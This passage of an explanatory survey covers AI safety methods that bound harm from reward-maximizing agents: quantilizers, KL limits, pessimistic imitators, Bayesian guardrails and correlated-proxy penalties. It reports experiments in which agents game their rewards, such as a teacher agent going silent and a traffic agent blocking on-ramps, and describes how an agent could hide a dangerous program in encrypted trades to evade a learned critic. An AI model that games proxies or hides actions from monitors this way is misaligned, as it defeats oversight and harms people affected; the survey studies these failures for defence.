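Cohen and Hutter's argument concerns models that only imitate. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and a colleague, 2024) reaches a less comforting conclusion about agents that maximize a reward while their designers limit their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from an imitative model. The paper first shows that a person and an agent can both be very close to the same model, by the usual measures, while the agent's KL divergence from the person is infinite. This happens if the model and the agent occasionally take an action that the person never takes.

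Their main result concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of what people do and gives more weight to shorter ones. Suppose one explanation is that traders will carry on as before, and another is that they will do so only until the exchange first opens on a Sunday, then maximize profit whatever the consequences. If the exchange has never opened on a Sunday, both explanations fit the record equally well. If the second is 20 bits longer, the imitator gives it about a millionth of the first one's weight, and no amount of weekday data can change that ratio.

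An agent that maximizes profit can take advantage of this. Once the exchange opens on a Sunday, the agent can adopt the ruthless explanation at a KL divergence of about 14 nats (units based on natural logarithms). Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that after any event that has never happened before, some policy can achieve a nearly optimal score while staying within a certain divergence of the imitator. That divergence depends mainly on the length of the shortest program that describes the event and the score, and not directly on how much data the imitator has or how safely people behaved. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened, and they prove that this effect is extremely slow.

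A quantilizer offers more protection here than an agent with a large KL budget. In a single choice with q = 0.01, it can raise a one-in-a-million probability to at most one in 10,000. That is acceptable if the harm has a cost of 1, but not if the cost is 1,000. A program for ruthless trading would probably need many more than 20 additional bits, so it would be even rarer. The protection weakens quickly if the agent quantilizes several choices separately. Each choice with q = 0.01 can add up to 4.6 nats of divergence from the reference policy, so three can reach 13.8.

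### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument on Mixtral, a language model trained to predict text. Mixtral wrote the student's lines in a conversation, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's. A second model rated how positive each student reply was, and that rating was the agent's reward. The agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation, measured from what Mixtral would have written as the teacher.

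With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to stay silent too, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The first few silences used much of the agent's budget. After that, Mixtral assigned a higher probability to more silence, so continuing used very little of it. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it followed the same strategy with moderate success.

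A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a quantilizer that picks whole conversations with q of about 1/22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." They could measure only the agent's distance from the model, which stayed within 10 nats. If they are right about the training data, the agent was more than 10 nats from the people whose writing the model had learned to predict.

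GPT-3.5 compared pairs of conversations and picked ordinary Mixtral over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty messages were about as frequent as in the shorter ones at 10 nats and more frequent at 20.

The experiment shows an agent using a small budget to push a model into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow. A quantilizer that chose among whole conversations with a very small q could do the same. However, a silent teacher is a mild failure, and Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator. The theory also depends on the best strategies being generally simple, which the experiment doesn't show.

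### An imitator that asks for help

The alternative that Cohen and colleagues propose uses an imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person's behavior gives it, rather than averaging over the models. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person what to do. The table shows an invented case with three equally plausible models of a trader.

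| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Sell | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.447 | 0.40 |
| Spread a false rumor | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | – | 0.10 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator would spread the rumor about once in 300 choices, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise that to one in three. The pessimistic imitator never spreads it, because two of the models assign it zero probability.

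If an accurate model of the trader is among those considered, the lowest probability can't exceed the trader's own. Writing ν(a) for the lowest probability and γ(a) for the trader's, an agent that takes each action with probability at most ν(a)/q satisfies

Q(a) ≤ ν(a)/q ≤ γ(a)/q

The quantilizer's guarantee then holds relative to the person, not just to a model of them. Cohen and colleagues prove the corresponding result for KL limits. The agent must be free to ask for help when it can't find enough permitted actions.

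The imitator has to consider enough models to be confident of including an accurate one, but the more it considers, the more their predictions differ and the more often it asks. Requests become rarer over time because the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum, but the decline can still be fairly slow. For example, the probability could be 2.5% at the ten-thousandth action and 0.4% at the millionth.

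The larger obstacle is that nobody knows how to build a practical version. Comparing several trained models might be a start, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the models cover all the important possibilities. They also acknowledge that keeping an agent from behaving in radically inhuman ways could limit how far it surpasses people.

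*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes an agent that maximizes reward most of the time and hands control to a trusted mentor in unfamiliar situations. Its rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its model of the world allows for a very large loss. Once the agent expects high rewards, trying something new can gain it little and might bring that loss. A mentor takes over if the agent's predicted value falls too low. Mentors also take over at random, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them. A mentor only has to know one safe action, which is easier than recognizing every dangerous one.

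Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor almost all the time, and that its reward-maximizing part is never the first to trigger an event with a sufficiently simple description. Like the pessimistic imitator, the agent is an idealized design that no computer could run exactly. The safety result also does not limit how often the agent may repeat what a mentor has done once. If a trader acting as mentor has ever placed an order that overloaded the exchange, the result no longer prevents the agent from placing such orders whenever they would increase its reward.

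## Bounding harm without a single judged cost

Designers can estimate the reference policy's expected cost from reviews or track records, but both can miss harms that nobody recognizes. Other proposals for a guarantee require different information. Designers could protect only against costs that a computer can learn to detect, block any action that looks dangerous under some plausible theory of the world, or assume only that the proxy utility tracks true utility in ordinary circumstances.

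### Costs that a computer can learn

The quantilizer's guarantee covers every non-negative cost function, including ones too intricate for any computer to evaluate. A commenter on Taylor's first post on quantilizers suggested protecting only against cost functions that a computer can learn and evaluate efficiently. Sampling is slow when q is very small, so the commenter wanted an agent that could search for good actions instead. Such an agent needs some other way to stay within the 1/q limit.

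The commenter proposed training the agent and a cost function together, adjusting both in small steps. Another user described a similar game, in which one system acts and a second bets that the action came from the agent rather than the reference policy.

The bets can be set up like this. A critic sees a mixture of actions, half from the agent and half from γ, and stakes a non-negative amount c(a) on each. If the action came from the agent, the critic wins the stake. If it came from γ, the critic loses 1/q times the stake. Let P be the agent's policy. The critic's average profit is then half of

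E_P[c] − E_γ[c]/q

The critic's expected profit is positive exactly when the agent's expected cost under c exceeds the quantilizer's limit. The critic therefore learns to bet on whatever the agent does too often, while the agent learns to earn proxy utility without giving the critic a profit. If the critic could learn any function, the best such agent would be a quantilizer. In practice, the limit holds only for cost functions the critic can learn.

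The critic doesn't need information about which actions are harmful. Suppose q = 0.01 and the agent places a certain kind of order 500 times as often as human traders do. The critic can profit by betting on that kind of order even if nobody knows that it overloads the exchange's software. The method can therefore limit how much the agent multiplies a harm that reviewers miss, provided the critic can find a pattern in it.

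Other harms fall outside the class. Suppose q = 0.1 and the critic can measure only the size of an order. A tenth of human traders' orders are large, and the agent places only large ones, which is just within the limit. But all of the agent's orders are of a kind that overloads the exchange, and only one in 10,000 of the human traders' orders is of that kind. The agent has made this harm 10,000 times as common without giving the critic any profit.

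A critic can also overlook rare actions because it learns from samples. If γ takes an action with a cost of 1,000,000 once in a billion choices and the agent takes it once in 100,000, the expected cost rises from 0.001 to 10, a thousand times the limit for q = 0.1. A sample of 10,000 agent actions has about a 90% chance of not including that action.

Deliberate concealment is even harder to catch. In Taylor's example, an agent makes trades that spell out a dangerous program for another computer to read. If the agent always made the same million trades, the critic could learn to recognize it. But if the agent encrypted the program with a new key each time, in a form the other computer could still read, its trades would look random.

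This method requires people to supply draws from γ, a value for q, and a critic good enough to detect the patterns that matter. They do not have to label any action as harmful during training. The method only limits the agent's cost relative to the reference policy's, so they still need a cost ceiling from another source.

### The most alarming plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, derive a limit that does not involve a reference policy. The limit applies separately to each action an agent proposes, so designers do not have to divide by q. They need a collection of theories about how the world works, each of which gives a probability of harm for any proposed action. A guardrail blocks the action if that probability is too high under any theory that is still plausible.

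Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which one. If the members vote, the majority may overrule the correct member. But the highest probability of harm that any member gives is at least as high as the correct member's.

Each theory starts with a prior weight, and its current weight is proportional to that prior multiplied by the probability it gave to the data so far. The system ranks the theories by current weight and treats a theory as plausible if its weight is at least a share α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it.

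Let w be the prior weight of the true theory and δ the chance of failure that the designers will accept. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α < δ × w, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every moment and for every proposed action a,

P(harm | a, true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | a, theory) among the plausible theories

The proof works because the true theory is unlikely to lose most of its weight when the data come from it. The reciprocal of its weight never rises on average, so the chance that the reciprocal ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight stays at or above δ × w, which is more than α. Since the combined weight of any group of theories is at most 1, the true theory then passes the test and remains in the plausible set.

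This result holds even when the data depend on the agent's earlier actions. If the observations are independent, a simpler rule eventually works, which is to use the theory with the highest product of weight and probability of harm. The theorem does not give the number of observations this takes, and an agent's observations are rarely independent.

### An example with three theories

Suppose a trading agent proposes a plan that uses a new kind of order. The designers will allow the plan only if the chance of harm is at most 0.01. They have three theories.

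| Theory | Prior weight | Current weight | Chance that the plan does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange can handle the orders | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.0001 |
| The orders sometimes delay other trades | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.005 |
| The orders can overload the exchange's software | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.3 |

The delay theory has about 8% of the combined weight of the top two, and the overload theory has 2% of the total. The verdict depends on the cut-off:

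| Cut-off α | Plausible theories | Highest chance of harm | Verdict | Minimum probability that the limit holds if the overload theory is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | First only | 0.0001 | Allow | 60% |
| 0.05 | First two | 0.005 | Allow | 80% |
| 0.01 | All three | 0.3 | Block | 96% |

The average chance of harm under the theories' current weights is about 0.0065, so a guardrail that used this average would also allow the plan.

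A cut-off of 0.01 protects these designers with at least 95% probability, whichever theory is true. A realistic collection of theories would be far larger. With a million equally weighted theories, the same protection requires the cut-off α to be below one in 20 million, and nearly every action is likely to look dangerous under some theory that passes a cut-off that low. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution among their open problems and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior might help.

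One experiment tested the guardrail on a simulated agent that chose among ten options up to 25 times. Its payoffs depended on ten hidden yes-or-no settings, which gave 1,024 theories with equal prior weight. Any payoff above a threshold caused an explosion and ended the run, so the most rewarding options were also the most dangerous. The guardrail rarely blocked anything when α was near 1, and explosions were frequent, while an α near 0 blocked almost everything and the agent earned little. Values in between worked about as well as a guardrail that used the weighted average. The theorem would require α below about 0.00005 for 95% protection here.

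Even perfect knowledge of the true theory did not prevent explosions when the guardrail allowed a risk of up to 0.1 per choice. A risk of 0.1 on each of 25 choices gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion. A limit of 0.01 per choice would still allow a 22% chance.

The guarantee fails if the true theory has a prior weight of zero, because data can never raise that weight. If nobody had thought of the overload theory, the guardrail would have allowed the plan at every cut-off. People must therefore supply a collection of theories that includes the truth, which is hard when nobody has considered the harm. Designers could include far more theories than people can think of individually, but they would then need a much lower cut-off and far more computation. Bengio and colleagues hope that partial explanations of what might go wrong could eventually remove the need for a single theory that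 is right about everything.

### Who defines the harm event

In Bengio and colleagues' framework, harm is a yes-or-no event. Developers do not have to write a rule for it, but they need a process that produces data about harm. The paper leaves that process to future work. People could record whether harm occurred, or a language model could judge outcomes from a written description, though its judgments might be unreliable. Bengio and colleagues consider it impractical to label large numbers of examples by hand, and favor systems that learn to interpret written statements and treat competing interpretations as separate theories.

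If one interpretation of "harm" included lost pensions and another did not, the guardrail would use the more alarming one as long as both remained plausible. This is much like giving each group of reviewers a veto. Someone still has to write the statement, choose the baseline and decide how severe an effect must be to count. Since a yes-or-no event doesn't show how severe the harm is, designers would need a separate event and limit for each level of harm.

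If people record the harm, their errors affect the weights of the theories. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory of when harm occurs with a theory of when the records show harm. As long as the records are correct, both theories predict the same data, so the data cannot be used to tell them apart. When a record is wrong, the theory of actual harm loses weight.

For example, suppose the two theories start with equal weights, and reviewers always pass plans that overload the exchange. Under the theory of actual harm, the record of such a plan has a 90% chance of showing harm, while the other theory correctly predicts a clean record. After two of these plans, the weight of the theory of actual harm is just under 0.01, so a cut-off of 0.01 excludes it. In the earlier example of a blind spot, reviewers passed about 50 such actions.

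This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that the data come from the true theory. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a cut-off low enough to keep both theories while the records are still accurate, and counting any tampering with the records as harm. The system could then avoid the first act of tampering. That may protect against an agent that corrupts the records, but not against a blind spot the reviewers have had from the start.

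### A proxy that correlates with true utility

Designers usually choose a proxy because it works in ordinary circumstances. In normal traffic, for instance, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this into an assumption about the reference policy. For a single choice, let U be an action's proxy utility, V its true utility, and σ_U and σ_V their standard deviations under γ. The proxy is r-correlated if

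r = E_γ[(U − E_γ[U]) × (V − E_γ[V])]/(σ_U × σ_V)

and r is above zero. The proxy can be completely wrong about actions that γ never takes. Laidlaw and colleagues say that reward hacking occurs when an agent that optimizes such a proxy ends up with lower true utility than the reference policy.

They then prove a lower limit on how much an agent's policy P improves on γ, provided that P takes only actions that γ can produce. Write g for the gain in proxy utility, (E_P[U] − E_γ[U])/σ_U. Then

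(E_P[V] − E_γ[V])/σ_V ≥ (g − √((1 − r²) × χ²))/r

Here χ², the chi-squared divergence, is the average of P(a)/γ(a) over the actions the agent takes, minus 1. It measures how far the agent's policy is from the reference policy. A quantilizer makes each action it keeps 1/q times as likely, so its χ² is 1/q − 1.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every true utility function that has correlation r with the proxy and calculate the worst result for the agent. In the same units, the improvement in the worst case is

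r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

They train the agent to maximize this figure. The table shows both formulas applied to the quantilizer that picks from the best two of ten trading plans. It has q = 0.2, so χ² = 4. Its average proxy utility is 9.5, compared with 5.5 for the reference policy, so g is about 1.39.

| Correlation r | Improvement guaranteed by Laidlaw and colleagues | Worst case by Liu and colleagues |
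|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.68 | −0.55 |
| 0.7 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Both figures become positive at a correlation of about 0.72. Stronger selection requires a better proxy. If proxy utility is normally distributed, a quantilizer needs a correlation above about 0.81 for q = 0.1, 0.96 for q = 0.01 and 0.9992 for q = 0.0001.

### Experiments with correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues trained agents on five tasks in which the proxy correlated with the true reward under a reference policy. In the traffic task, an agent that maximized average speed blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The pandemic proxy left out political costs, and the glucose proxy gave more weight to the price of insulin than to the patient's health.

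The researchers compared two penalties for keeping an agent close to the reference policy. The usual KL penalty applies to the agent's choice of action in each situation, and the χ² penalty applies to how often it reaches each situation and takes each action there. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better).

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on choices | χ² penalty on situations and actions |
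|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

In every task, maximizing the proxy alone did much worse than the reference policy, while maximizing it with the χ² penalty did better than the reference policy. The KL penalty on choices did not help in the glucose task, because giving slightly less insulin each time can eventually take a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

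These results make the method look better than it would in real use. The researchers had a true reward for each task, which in the language-model task was the score from a larger reward model, and they reported the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. Liu and colleagues point out that designers cannot choose the penalty strength this way when the true reward is unknown.

Liu and colleagues' agents had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' agents and did about as well on the true reward. But the worst-case figures leave out any run in which the agent did something the reference policy never does, and the correlation doesn't limit how bad such actions can be. Liu and colleagues found that the earlier agents still took some of these actions, because the network that compared the agent with the reference policy had too little training. This network does much the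 same job as the critic in the betting game. More training greatly reduced the problem, but Liu and colleagues say the network may still miss rare events.

They also tried a version that assumes true utility is a weighted sum of known features, such as commute time and acceleration, with unknown weights. Like the suggestion to use learnable cost functions, this restricts the possible costs. It gave the best worst-case results when rewards were built from the features used in training, but did less well when the evaluation included features left out of training. If lost pensions are not among the features, no choice of weights will give them a cost.

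### Estimating the correlation

To calculate r, designers need the true utility of a sample of actions from γ, which reviewers were supposed to provide. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a learned proxy has a correlation of at least 1 − ε if its mean squared error is at most ε times the variance of true utility. But that error has to be measured against true utility, and a proxy that closely matches people's ratings may still be wrong where those ratings are wrong.

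Rare harms can also make the estimated correlation far too high. Suppose true utility equals proxy utility in the trading example, except that one action in 10,000 does hidden harm of 1,000, regardless of its proxy utility. The true correlation is about 0.28. A sample of 1,000 actions has a 90% chance of containing no harmful ones. In that case, the correlation appears to be 1, and the formula requires no penalty for moving away from the reference policy. If reviewers can't detect the harm, the correlation appears to be 1 however many actions they examine.

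Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r, the assumed correlation. For each task, they tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 to 0.9. Since each worst case depends on r, a good result does not show that the assumed correlation is correct.

### Improvement and absolute harm

Even if designers knew r exactly, both formulas would compare the agent only with the reference policy. If the reference policy's average true utility is 50 below that of doing nothing and σ_V is 10, an agent that improves on the reference policy by 0.63 standard deviations is still about 44 below doing nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues can guarantee that the agent is close to the best possible policy only when the reference policy is already close to the best.

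A positive limit would still be valuable because the agent would do at least as well as the reference policy on average, whereas the quantilizer's guarantee allows an expected cost up to 1/q times as high. Designers who trusted the correlation would therefore not need a reference policy a hundred times safer than the agent has to be.

But true utility is good minus harm, while the cost ceiling applies to harm alone. Suppose the reference policy does harm of 1 and good of 3 on average, while the agent does harm of 5 and good of 10. The agent's average true utility is 5, compared with 2 for the reference policy, so it counts as an improvement even though it does five times as much harm.
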